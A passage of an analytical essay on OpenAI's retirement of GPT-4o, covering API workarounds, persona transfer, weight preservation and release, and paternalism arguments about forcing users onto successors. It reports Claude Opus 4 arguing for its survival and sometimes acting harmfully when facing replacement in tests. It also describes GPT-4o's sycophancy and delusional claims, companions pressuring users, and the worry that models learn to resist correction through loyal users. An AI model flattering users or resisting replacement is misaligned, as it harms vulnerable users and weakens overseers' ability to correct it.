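For individuals, the API was the main way to keep using GPT-4o after February 2026, but those who moved to it recovered only some of what they had used in the app.

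| Part of GPT-4o in ChatGPT | What an API user could recover after 17 February 2026 |
|---|---|
| The model | The 2024 snapshots, but not the version of March 2025 |
| OpenAI's instructions to the model | Instructions that the user wrote instead |
| Past conversations | Saved text, sent again with each request |
| Memory | A summary that the user kept up to date, or a program that did so |
| The app and its features | Another app, or one the user built |

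The API did let people avoid routing. OpenAI described its router as part of ChatGPT, while API requests name the model that should answer. For the same reason, the API lacked a safeguard that OpenAI had introduced for people in distress. Users who went to this much trouble to keep GPT-4o were probably among those most attached to it, and they had less protection than in the app.

Using the API could also be expensive, because a program normally resends the conversation so far with every new message. Suppose a user's messages average 200 tokens and the replies 300. Over 40 exchanges, the program sends about 398,000 tokens and receives 12,000. At the price of chatgpt-4o-latest, the alias for the version used in ChatGPT, the conversation would cost $1.99 for input and $0.18 for output, or $2.17. One such conversation a day would cost about $65 a month, more than three times the price of a Plus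 subscription. Replacing the oldest messages with a summary would cut the cost but leave the model with less of the history to work from.

A user could try to recover more of the 2025 manner by fine-tuning one of the 2024 snapshots on saved conversations. The fine-tuned model would imitate the later version's replies, including any sycophantic ones in the examples. OpenAI will also end this option in January 2027, and Digital Matters points out that customers will then have no OpenAI base model for retraining their fine-tuned versions.

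The API's effect on resistance is hard to judge. Some technically skilled users may have protested less because they still had a version of GPT-4o, but protest revived in October 2026 as OpenAI prepared to shut down the oldest snapshot. API access seems to have delayed the final loss for a small group without ending the dispute.

### Moving memories and personas

Users can also keep the same companion on a new model. The simplest way is to give the new model a written persona and a summary of past conversations. A provider can make this easier by passing memories to the new model automatically, as OpenAI did when it moved existing chats to GPT-5.

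Carrying a shared history over to the new model makes sense because many users connect that history with the relationship. In Wu's data, 63% of the posts that valued personalised support or a history of working together also mentioned trust or the continuity of the relationship. But a successor that remembers everything can still be unsettling if it replies differently. IBTimes UK's *Redditors Who Believe They Are in Relationships With AI Launch Petition* compares the experience to talking to someone who "sounds similar but isn't quite the same".

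A closer imitation requires training, which a developer can do by fine-tuning an open-weights model on GPT-4o's saved replies. Ibrahim and colleagues used fine-tuning to make five models warmer with 1,617 conversations, which suggests that a group of users could change a model's tone by pooling their transcripts. The transcripts would not give the model GPT-4o's knowledge or its skill with situations they did not cover.

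The safety of a transferred persona depends on both the new model and the persona description. If the description tells the companion always to take the user's side, the old model's sycophancy may carry over. Naveed and Fain made GPT-5.4-mini strongly sycophantic with an instruction alone. A newer model might still recognise a crisis better than GPT-4o while flattering the user just as much.

Users who switch to another company's chatbot may see that model retired too. Some people who had lost GPT-4o settled on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In April 2026, members of a Reddit forum for people in relationships with AI shared a petition to save that model. One wrote, "I haven't stopped grieving." IBTimes UK found no confirmed shutdown date at the time. Anthropic then listed the model as active, with retirement no sooner than 29 September. By November, TecAdmin had given a tentative API retirement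 date of 30 November and named Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement.

The petition shows that people can become attached to the substitute and face the same loss again, though it doesn't show how many people moved successfully. A transfer is more likely to last if the user keeps the persona and history in files they control and accepts that the companion will sound somewhat different after each move.

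### Anthropic's preservation policy

A provider can stop serving a model and still keep its weights. On 4 November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had released publicly, and of models it used heavily internally, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic called this a low-cost first step that would allow it to bring back a past model. It hopes to make its past models publicly available again, but has not said when.

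thezvi's *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* notes that Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights ends with the company, and suggests that Anthropic also arrange for someone else to take over the weights if it closes. Such an arrangement would matter most in a bankruptcy, when the weights might be among the company's most valuable assets.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the policy. Some users value a particular model, and retiring it keeps researchers from comparing it with newer ones. The company also wanted to reduce the risk that models would act harmfully to avoid being replaced. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival when it faced replacement, and it sometimes behaved harmfully when the scenario left it no ethical way to make its case. Anthropic's most speculative reason was that models might have experiences or preferences that matter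 morally.

Anthropic interviews each model before retirement and records its answers about its development and use, without promising to act on them. In a trial of this procedure, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave mostly neutral answers about its retirement but asked for more support for users who had come to value particular models. Anthropic responded with a support page on moving between models, but published no figures on whether the page helped users.

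After Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, all paying users of the Claude app could still talk to it, and developers could request API access. Anthropic said in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that it intended to grant these requests liberally. It chose Opus 3 because many users and researchers loved the model's character and found it interesting to study, but it did not promise to do the same for later models.

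Anthropic also gave Opus 3 a newsletter, because the model had expressed a wish to share its reflections. Staff review the essays but don't edit them. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* treats the newsletter as part of Anthropic's habit of making software seem human. Interviewing models and publishing their essays could make later retirements harder, because it may encourage people to see the models as persons and grieve for them more.

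The Opus 3 case shows that a large provider can keep a popular old model running for subscribers. It is a less useful guide to GPT-4o because Anthropic described Opus 3 as its most aligned model at the time of its release, while OpenAI would have had to keep offering a model that it had publicly admitted was sycophantic and that featured in lawsuits over users' deaths.

Storing the weights without serving them exposes no users to the model and preserves evidence that may be needed later. Once OpenAI shuts down the last GPT-4o snapshots, outside researchers will no longer be able to run new tests on the model through the standard API. If OpenAI keeps the weights, it could still let selected researchers or a court's experts examine them. However, users who want to talk to GPT-4o would be unable to do so unless the company changed its mind.

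### Releasing GPT-4o's weights

Some Keep4o supporters want OpenAI to let others run GPT-4o. On 7 October 2026, a supporter who posts as BlueBeba proposed an "archival" release. According to 量子位, he compared asking for the trained model alone to asking for a finished dish without the recipe. He also complained that OpenAI considered GPT-4o outdated enough to retire but too valuable ever to release.

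Under the proposal, OpenAI would no longer have to pay to serve the model. Most people could not run such a model on a home computer, but other companies could host it if the licence allowed commercial use. Users could then choose between providers, and no single provider could take the model away from everyone.

Technology companies have made a similar argument for open weights in general. IT-Online's *Tech leaders clash over open source AI* (2026) reprints a July 2026 letter in which companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta argued that customers should not be locked into one provider or lose what they have built up over time. The letter was about businesses, but people who had spent a year working with or confiding in GPT-4o made much the same complaint.

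The letter also concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". The main one, Shivam explains in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*, is that nobody can recall the weights after release and the developer can no longer monitor or restrict their use. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the overly agreeable version of GPT-4o for all ChatGPT users in about a day. If it had released that version's weights, it could have published a corrected model, but people could have kept running the faulty one.

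A released GPT-4o would also lack ChatGPT's router, parental controls and crisis features unless the new host built its own. A companion app could train the model to be more flattering and offer it to lonely teenagers. OpenAI could refuse to license such uses, but the licence would be difficult to enforce against anonymous or foreign operators.

Supporters reply that GPT-4o is not especially dangerous. A coalition that asked in July for the March 2025 version pointed to OpenAI's safety report of August 2024, which rated the model's risks in cybersecurity, biology and autonomous action as low. This is a reasonable answer to the fear that criminals would use GPT-4o to build weapons or break into computers, particularly now that much more capable models exist. But those ratings don't cover sycophancy or emotional dependence, and the report came out seven months before the version the coalition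 wanted.

The stronger argument for releasing GPT-4o's weights is that withholding them prevents little of this harm. Other open-weights models are already available, and with a modest amount of training a developer can make one warm and agreeable enough for a flattering companion app. Releasing GPT-4o would still add some risk, because its name and existing following would attract people who had already become attached to it, including some who had been harmed.

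OpenAI's position on open weights is not entirely clear. IT-Online lists it among the companies seeking more restrictions, while Shivam reports that it supported the July letter's case against blanket restrictions. Supporting other companies' right to release models does not commit OpenAI to releasing GPT-4o. It has released the weights of smaller models, but it decided to do so before launching them, so it could test them with open release in mind.

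The coalition's minimum demand is a public promise not to delete the weights. This would match the core of Anthropic's policy, cost little and add almost no risk for users. OpenAI could also still release the weights in later years, when GPT-4o's abilities will be less remarkable and there may be better evidence about its effects on people.

### The measures compared

| Measure | Effect on safety | Effect on resistance | Evidence |
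|---|---|---|---|
| Longer notice and overlap | Prolongs use of the old model, but gives people time to prepare | Answers complaints about suddenness, but not about the loss itself | Users' accounts and imagined updates; no comparison of notice periods |
| Routing | Protects against emergencies that the system detects, but not slow harm | Provoked a new protest, partly because users could not easily see each switch | OpenAI's results combine routing with other changes |
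| Adjustable warmth | Depends on whether warmth raises sycophancy at each setting | May satisfy people who miss the style, but fewer who miss a companion | Experiments on other models; no published test of OpenAI's settings |
| Access for paying users or adults | Exposes fewer people, though perhaps the most attached | Calms those who keep access and postpones the dispute | OpenAI's restoration of GPT-4o in August 2025 |
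| Access through the API | Lacks ChatGPT's router | Helps a small, skilled group for a time | The 2024 snapshots stayed available, but not the version of March 2025 |
| Transfer of memory and persona | Depends on the new model and on the user's instructions | Helps people who see the companion as separate from the model | Users' accounts, and a petition to save one of the substitutes |
| Preservation of the weights | Adds almost no risk for users and allows later research | Offers little to people who want to use the model now | Anthropic's policy since November 2025 |
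| Release of the weights | Removes the provider's ability to correct or withdraw the model | Would meet the demand for lasting access if someone hosted the model | No release of GPT-4o; other open-weights models show that recall is impossible |

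## Whether a provider is justified in forcing the change

In February 2026, OpenAI moved GPT-4o's remaining users to a newer model, even though many of them didn't want to switch. Companies often discontinue products, and a bakery that stops making a type of bread owes its customers little. The case is different when a provider, or someone defending it, argues that people are better off without the product they want.

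Philosophers call this reasoning paternalism. In Gerald Dworkin's widely used definition, someone acts paternalistically when they interfere with another person's liberty or autonomy without consent because they believe it will do that person good. OpenAI justified the February retirement by low usage and improved successors, so by its own account it was not acting paternalistically. Altman had come closer to a paternalistic argument in August 2025. Lin reports that, in an interview published the day after the first removal, Altman portrayed the objectors as wanting a "yes man" and warned against unhealthy reliance on AI for psychological support.

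The paternalist case for forcing the change has four premises:

1. The old model seriously harms some of its users.
2. Those users cannot judge the harm well, because the trait that harms them also pleases them.
3. The successor would harm them less.
4. No milder measure would protect them.

### Harm to some users and help to others

Some people were harmed while using ChatGPT, though it is harder to show that GPT-4o caused the harm. Platformer summarised two newspaper investigations from August 2025. The Wall Street Journal analysed 96,000 conversations posted online since May 2023 and found dozens in which ChatGPT made delusional or otherworldly claims to users who seemed to believe them. The New York Times examined 300 hours of conversation with a man who briefly thought he had discovered a mathematical formula that could take down the internet. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages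 of the conversation saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features. People choose which chats to post, and the Journal's collection began a year before GPT-4o existed, so neither investigation gives a rate of harm for the model.

There is a little evidence that losing GPT-4o helped some people. *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, an essay from September 2025, describes users who posted large amounts of mystical writing by chatbot characters, which seemed to feed the users' false beliefs. Its author saw this posting decline in August and thought GPT-4o's removal was the likely cause. Some of the users went back to posting about their earlier interests. However, this is one observer's impression of online communities, and paying users had the model back within days.

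Many other users said that GPT-4o had helped them. Lin quotes one who described the value, for a neurodivergent person, of "having a space that adapts to your brain, not the other way around". Even roon, the OpenAI employee who hoped the model would die soon, wrote that extremely depressed people had told him a chatbot, almost always GPT-4o, was keeping them from a darker place. He thought this was probably a good thing, unless it was a short-term substitute for something better in the long term.

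Both kinds of report can be accurate, since they come from different people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the evidence on AI companions mixed and says their effects seem to depend on the user, the chatbot's design and how people use it. Dworkin called paternalism "impure" when it restricts more people than it protects. GPT-4o's retirement was impure because it took the model away from a novelist who used it to try out dialogue as well as from someone in a manic episode. The provider can't tell the novelist that the removal is for her own good, so it has to argue that protecting the other person is worth her loss.

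Sycophancy can also hurt people who never use the chatbot. Cheng and colleagues found that participants were less willing to apologise after an AI took their side in a quarrel, which is bad for the other person. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that preventing harm to others is the only good reason to force an adult to do something. A provider could cite this harm to others without being paternalistic. But that reason applies to every sycophantic model, including any successor that flatters users, so it supports better training more directly than retiring one model.

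### Whether users can judge for themselves

Mill allowed one kind of interference for a person's own sake. If someone is about to step onto a bridge that is certain to collapse, and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. Joel Feinberg developed this idea in *Harm to Self* (1986) as "soft" paternalism, which permits interference only when a choice is substantially involuntary, or until it's clear whether it is. Someone who chooses in ignorance or in a psychotic state isn't fully choosing the harm. "Hard" paternalism also overrides choices people make knowingly and freely.

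A sycophantic chatbot can put its user in the position of the man at the bridge. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people often described a flattering chatbot as objective. Users who mistake flattery for an impartial opinion misunderstand what they are using, and being satisfied with it doesn't correct the mistake. Drivers usually notice some sign that a car is defective, but users may think a chatbot that always agrees with them is working unusually well.

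Protesters reply that adults are entitled to take this risk. One petition, *Keep GPT‑4o as a Separate Legacy Model*, quotes Altman's phrase, "Treat adult users like adults." Adults are allowed to drink, gamble and stay with partners who are bad for them, and some users know that GPT-4o flatters them. People in one experiment seemed to choose a sycophantic chatbot because they felt understood, not because they thought its advice was better. A person who goes to a chatbot for comfort and to someone else for advice isn't obviously mistaken.

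Better safety data would not settle the matter for some protesters. Wu found that 34% of the posts citing users' rights as a reason to keep GPT-4o gave no other reason, a higher share than for any other main reason. These users could accept that the successor was better for them and still object that the choice should have been theirs.

Autonomy also involves more than getting the model one chooses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that supportive relationships can strengthen a person's autonomy, but that an AI companion might weaken it by creating emotional dependence. *We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents* (2025) says that respecting autonomy means giving users real control over how deep and intense their interactions become, and avoiding behaviour that fosters excessive dependence. A user who wants to talk to GPT-4o less and finds that she can't has lost some control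 over her life. For her, a limit might restore some autonomy. But she would have to tell the provider that she wants one, because two hours of conversation a day looks the same in its records whether or not the user regrets it.

Mill's example also assumes that the bridge is certain to collapse. If there is only a danger, Mill thought the bystander should warn the man and let him decide, unless the man is a child, delirious or otherwise unable to reflect. GPT-4o was a danger to some of its users, and most of them could understand a warning. Mill's reasoning therefore supports telling adults plainly that the model tends to agree with them and intervening more firmly with minors and people who show signs of psychosis or mania, but not removing the model from everyone.

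### Adaptive preferences

Another argument for overriding users' wishes is that those wishes may be a response to limited options. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster called a preference adaptive when a person unconsciously stops wanting what is out of reach, like Aesop's fox, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Lonely people may come to prefer a chatbot partly because they have no friends to talk to. Lin quotes a user who wrote, "Humans can't truly share feelings," and called AI the only one without prejudice or a personal agenda. This could be a considered opinion, or the user could have stopped wanting human company because it was out of reach.

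Serene Khader gives a fuller test in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). A preference is suspect if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, if it formed in conditions that were bad for them, and if they would probably give it up in better conditions. Some attachments to GPT-4o might meet all three criteria, but a post on X isn't enough to tell which ones. Khader also denies that people with such preferences lack autonomy, and thinks outsiders should work with them to change their circumstances rather than coerce them.

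Even if someone prefers a chatbot because nobody else is available, that doesn't justify retiring it. The remedy is to make other people available, through cheaper therapy or a club that meets nearby. Retiring the chatbot leaves that person with fewer options. It might push a few people to look for human company, but no study has tested this.

Elster's theory also implies that providers can't defend a retirement just by showing that complaints died down after six months. Some users may have come to like the successor, but others may have stopped wanting the old model because they could no longer get it.

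### Who decides that the successor is safer

In the published tests, OpenAI's newer models flattered users less than GPT-4o did and gave fewer bad replies to people in distress. But OpenAI ran most of these tests itself and chose which results to publish. It also had its own reasons to want users on a newer model, since it pays for the computing and faces the lawsuits over GPT-4o. Newton wrote in Platformer that people have little incentive to trust OpenAI or its competitors to pick a model for them, because platforms will push people towards the cheapest option when they can. The campaign website *Why Keep4o / Timeline* says OpenAI removed GPT-4o without any explanation backed by data.

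Lin makes a related charge against Altman, who warned people about depending on AI while he controlled their access to it. Lin likens him to a high priest and users to a congregation that has to plead with him. According to Wu, providers make decisions about a model, while users bear the consequences and have no stable way to be heard before a major change.

OpenAI's conflict of interest raises the standard of evidence that outsiders should expect, though it doesn't make the company's claims false. OpenAI also had a financial reason to keep GPT-4o, since subscribers were paying for it. Before the retirement, the company could have given independent researchers access to both models and published how often each one failed, as well as the percentage improvement. Without such a check, people told that a change is for their own good have to trust a company that benefits from it.

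### When a switch reduces harm: an illustration

Even if the successor is safer, moving people to it can do more harm than good. The move itself distresses some people, and this harm comes all at once, while the benefit builds up month by month. Switching reduces total harm only if

one-off harm of the switch < monthly reduction in harm × months of use avoided.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that for every 100,000 users, the old model causes four serious harms a month and the successor causes one. If people would otherwise have used the old model for another 12 months, switching avoids (4 − 1) × 12 = 36 harms. The switch is worth making if it causes 20 harms itself, since that leaves 16 fewer overall, but not if it causes 50, since that leaves 14 more.

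This calculation assumes that everyone moves to the successor. Suppose instead that a quarter of the users leave for another company's chatbot, which flatters them more and causes nine harms a month per 100,000 users. The average after the switch is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 3 harms a month. Switching now avoids only (4 − 3) × 12 = 12 harms.

| Invented case, per 100,000 users | Harms avoided in 12 months | Harms caused by the switch | Net result |
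|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves to the successor | 36 | 20 | 16 fewer |
| Everyone moves, and the switch is more distressing | 36 | 50 | 14 more |
| A quarter leave for a riskier service | 12 | 20 | 8 more |

The result depends on how many people leave. If a fraction q of users go to the riskier service, the monthly average is 1 + 8q harms, and the switch avoids 36 − 96q harms over the year. With a switching harm of 20, the switch does net harm if more than one sixth of users (about 17%) leave, even though everyone who stays is using a safer model.

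The same calculation applies to notice periods. Each extra month with the old model allows three harms that the new one would have prevented, so three months' notice is worth giving if it reduces the harm of switching by the equivalent of more than nine. New users have no attachment to lose, so their switching harm is close to zero and any real safety advantage is enough to justify starting them on the new model. A provider can therefore justify closing an old model to new users much more easily than taking it away from people who have relied on it for a year.

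For GPT-4o, all the important quantities are unknown:

- **Monthly harm from each model.** OpenAI's published comparisons count bad replies, and nobody knows how many bad replies lead to a serious harm.
- **Harm from the switch.** Studies have documented grief after such losses, but none has counted how many people became ill or how long it lasted.
- **Months of use avoided.** Some subscribers would have drifted away from GPT-4o within weeks, and others might have stayed for years.
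- **Where people went.** Wu's data end about six weeks after the retirement and do not capture longer-term migration. The risks of the services that people moved to are also unknown.
- **Harm that the old model prevented.** If GPT-4o kept two people in 100,000 from serious harm each month and the successor would not, the monthly reduction falls from three to one.

Adding up harms also requires a way to compare their severity. Two weeks of grief is much less serious than a suicide attempt, so preventing a few deaths could justify a switch that causes many mild harms. An average also doesn't show who gains and who loses. The person whom the switch protects from a delusion is probably not the one who loses her main source of company.

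### Whether a milder measure would do

Paternalists usually accept that they should choose the least restrictive measure that works. OpenAI had several milder options, including routing, warnings, usage limits and restricted access. A milder measure can be better even if it prevents less harm each month, because it avoids most of the harm of switching. If routing halved the hypothetical four harms a month, it would prevent 24 over a year. If it also caused no distress, it would be better than a forced switch that prevented 36 harms but caused 20, for a net reduction of 16. If the forced switch caused only five harms, its net reduction would be 31, and it would be better than routing.

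After withdrawing the sycophantic update of April 2025, OpenAI wrote that users should have more control over ChatGPT's behaviour "to the extent that it is safe and feasible". The #keep4o movement proposed a "Safety Waiver", which would presumably let adults accept GPT-4o's risks in return for access without interference. The movement's supporters compare GPT-4o to a prosthetic and claim, from their own survey, that disabled users often stayed off ChatGPT during crises to avoid the router's interventions. If so, some of the people the router was meant to protect stayed away because of it.

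A waiver would answer the charge of paternalism for people who are healthy and well informed when they sign it. It is a much weaker answer for someone who later becomes manic, because they may be unable to reconsider the waiver when they need protection. It also can't settle the claims of other people affected by the user's decisions.

A better policy would let users set their own limits in advance, as gamblers can bar themselves from casinos. A subscriber could ask to lose access after three hours in a day, or to have a friend contacted if her messages became incoherent. The provider would then be enforcing her own decision. Altman suggested something close to this in an August 2025 post, reproduced in *Bluesky Thread* (2025), where he wrote that ChatGPT could ask users how they were doing with their short- and long-term goals. People who doubted their own judgement about GPT-4o could have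 used such check-ins to decide whether to keep it. A sycophantic model would be a poor choice to conduct them, though, because it might tell users they were doing well when they were not.

OpenAI has not published evidence that it tried these measures on GPT-4o's regular users and found them inadequate, so the claim that nothing milder works is the least supported part of the paternalist case. The provider may still have ordinary business reasons to retire the model, because it doesn't have to pay indefinitely for measures that serve a small group. But it should then give those reasons rather than present a cost saving as a way to protect users.

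### Whether loyal users make a model harder to correct

Some people at OpenAI and in AI safety saw a different danger in the campaign. A developer that finds a fault in a model needs to be able to change or withdraw it, but users may fight the correction if the fault also makes them love the model. Roon wrote after the first removal that the "long tail of GPT-4o interactions scares me".

A model can become hard to remove without pursuing any goal, because training on approval favours replies that people like, some users become attached, and they protest when the provider tries to remove it. Naito argues that attachment shortens the period in which a provider or regulator can still change a model's behaviour. He compares four cases and finds that the backlash was worse where people were more attached and the change seemed less reversible. Users of the image generator Stable Diffusion complained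 about lost performance when it gained safety filters, while users of Replika and GPT-4o grieved. He recommends measuring attachment early, for example by tracking sustained daily use, so that providers can make corrections before attachment spreads.

Naito's posts cover only 48 hours, and later events support the more moderate conclusion that users' loyalty made correcting GPT-4o slower and harder but did not prevent it. OpenAI restored the model for six months, but within weeks it began routing sensitive messages away from it. It then retired GPT-4o during the busiest period of the protest.

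*The Rise of Parasitic AI* takes the worry further. Its author first thought GPT-4o had been lucky to "stumble" on a successful tactic when its users got it restored, but later became less sure. The essay warns that future models will know the tactic works. Models learn from internet text, which now includes many accounts of the campaign. The essay distinguishes behaviour that happens to spread a chatbot character, as a biological trait can spread without a plan, from behaviour the character adopts in order to spread. The author thinks the unplanned kind is more likely.

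Users' loyalty alone is not evidence of manipulation or intent on the model's part. Users also loved Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic considered well aligned. GPT-4o helped some users write protest messages, but a chatbot that helps people with whatever they ask would do that for any cause. A commenter on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* questioned the comparison with parasites on similar grounds. Users who believe these characters are sentient may be trying to help a fellow being in trouble, which could be misguided but is still voluntary.

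To find out whether GPT-4o pressured users to plead for it, researchers could examine its conversations, which would be better evidence than the number of pleas. They could check whether it raised its own retirement when the user hadn't, or urged people to campaign. They could also ask it for two petitions, one to keep it and one to retire it, and see whether it put more effort into the first. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users of AI companions describe behaviour that would count as pressure. The companions said they needed their users and called the relationship irreplaceable, and one constantly asked its user to reassure it that she loved it. If GPT-4o had often behaved like this, OpenAI would have had a reason to give less weight to the resulting pleas.

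Treating protest as a symptom is also unfair to the protesters. If opposing GPT-4o's removal shows that a user is under the model's influence, no objection can count. Some objections, such as those about short notice, were correct regardless of why people raised them.

If providers keep the models that users defend most fiercely, models that inspire devotion will last longer than equally good ones that don't, even if no model ever tries to save itself. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) notes a similar pressure to grant companions rights, whether or not their designers think the rights are warranted, and recommends that designers monitor how users see their companions' moral status. A provider could reduce such pressure by publishing its criteria for retirement when it launches a model. This would make it harder for users to save a faulty model by campaigning, or for the company to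 invent a reason for removing a good one.

### What a provider owes to people who came to depend on it

Critics of GPT-4o cite users' dependence on the model as a harm that justifies withdrawing it. But if the company helped create that dependence, it also gives users a claim against the company.

In *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, Lange (2026) argues that it is wrong, unless there are weightier reasons for it, to design a chatbot that invites the trust and commitment of a personal relationship while the provider can rewrite its behaviour from outside the conversation. The user has nobody inside the conversation to hold responsible for the change. A person can ask a friend who turns cold why they changed, but someone who complains to GPT-5 about the loss of GPT-4o is not talking to anyone who made the decision.

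Lange compares the provider to a financial firm. An adviser follows the firm's script for months, learning about a client's fears and family until the client relies on her. The firm can't then excuse itself by saying it made no formal promise, because it designed the service to produce that reliance and profited from it. A disclaimer in the contract doesn't cancel the obligation, and Lange thinks a chatbot's terms of service don't either. It also doesn't matter that users know they are talking to software, if the design encourages them to respond as they would to a person. By contrast, people who depend on an office program may be disappointed when it fails, but they don't feel that it has broken a commitment to them.

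OpenAI could object that it built ChatGPT as a general assistant and never intended to create companions. Lange's principle concerns reliance that a designer intends or knows it will produce, so the objection has some force for GPT-4o's first year. It weakens after OpenAI's survey of November 2024, in which users seemed sensitive to changes in personality. It fails after August 2025, because OpenAI then knew that some people were deeply attached to the model and kept selling access to those users and to new subscribers. Altman had also explicitly promised "plenty of notice", as Willison recorded, which created a separate obligation.

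Lange says that these obligations don't require OpenAI to sustain the relationship forever, but that the firm must not cultivate reliance while withholding the protections that such reliance calls for. He adds that a duty doesn't disappear when a stronger reason outweighs it. Even if OpenAI was right to retire GPT-4o, it still had a duty to its users to try to limit the damage.

*We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents* asks companies to be open about their terms, let users take their data with them, and acknowledge a duty of care to people who invest emotionally or financially in a companion. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* recommends preserving shared history across upgrades and warns against deliberately making older companions worse to push people onto new ones. OpenAI carried users' chats over to the new models. It could also have written individually to the heaviest users of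 GPT-4o, explained the change plainly, and, a few months later, checked on those who had agreed to a follow-up. This would have been feasible because, by OpenAI's count, they were only 0.1% of its daily users.

Showing users basic respect is even easier for a provider. Wu records that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the GPT-5 launch presentation. The joke was harmless to anyone who saw the model as outdated software, but some of the audience were about to lose something they confided in every day.

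The provider's hardest duty to meet concerns the successor. Users wanted it to be as warm and attentive as GPT-4o, and a warmer model would probably make the move less painful. But if users come to rely on it in the same way and the provider replaces it a few months later, the provider will have repeated what Lange considers the original wrong. To avoid this, the provider has to tell people from the start how long the model is likely to last, and encourage them to keep other sources of support while they use it.
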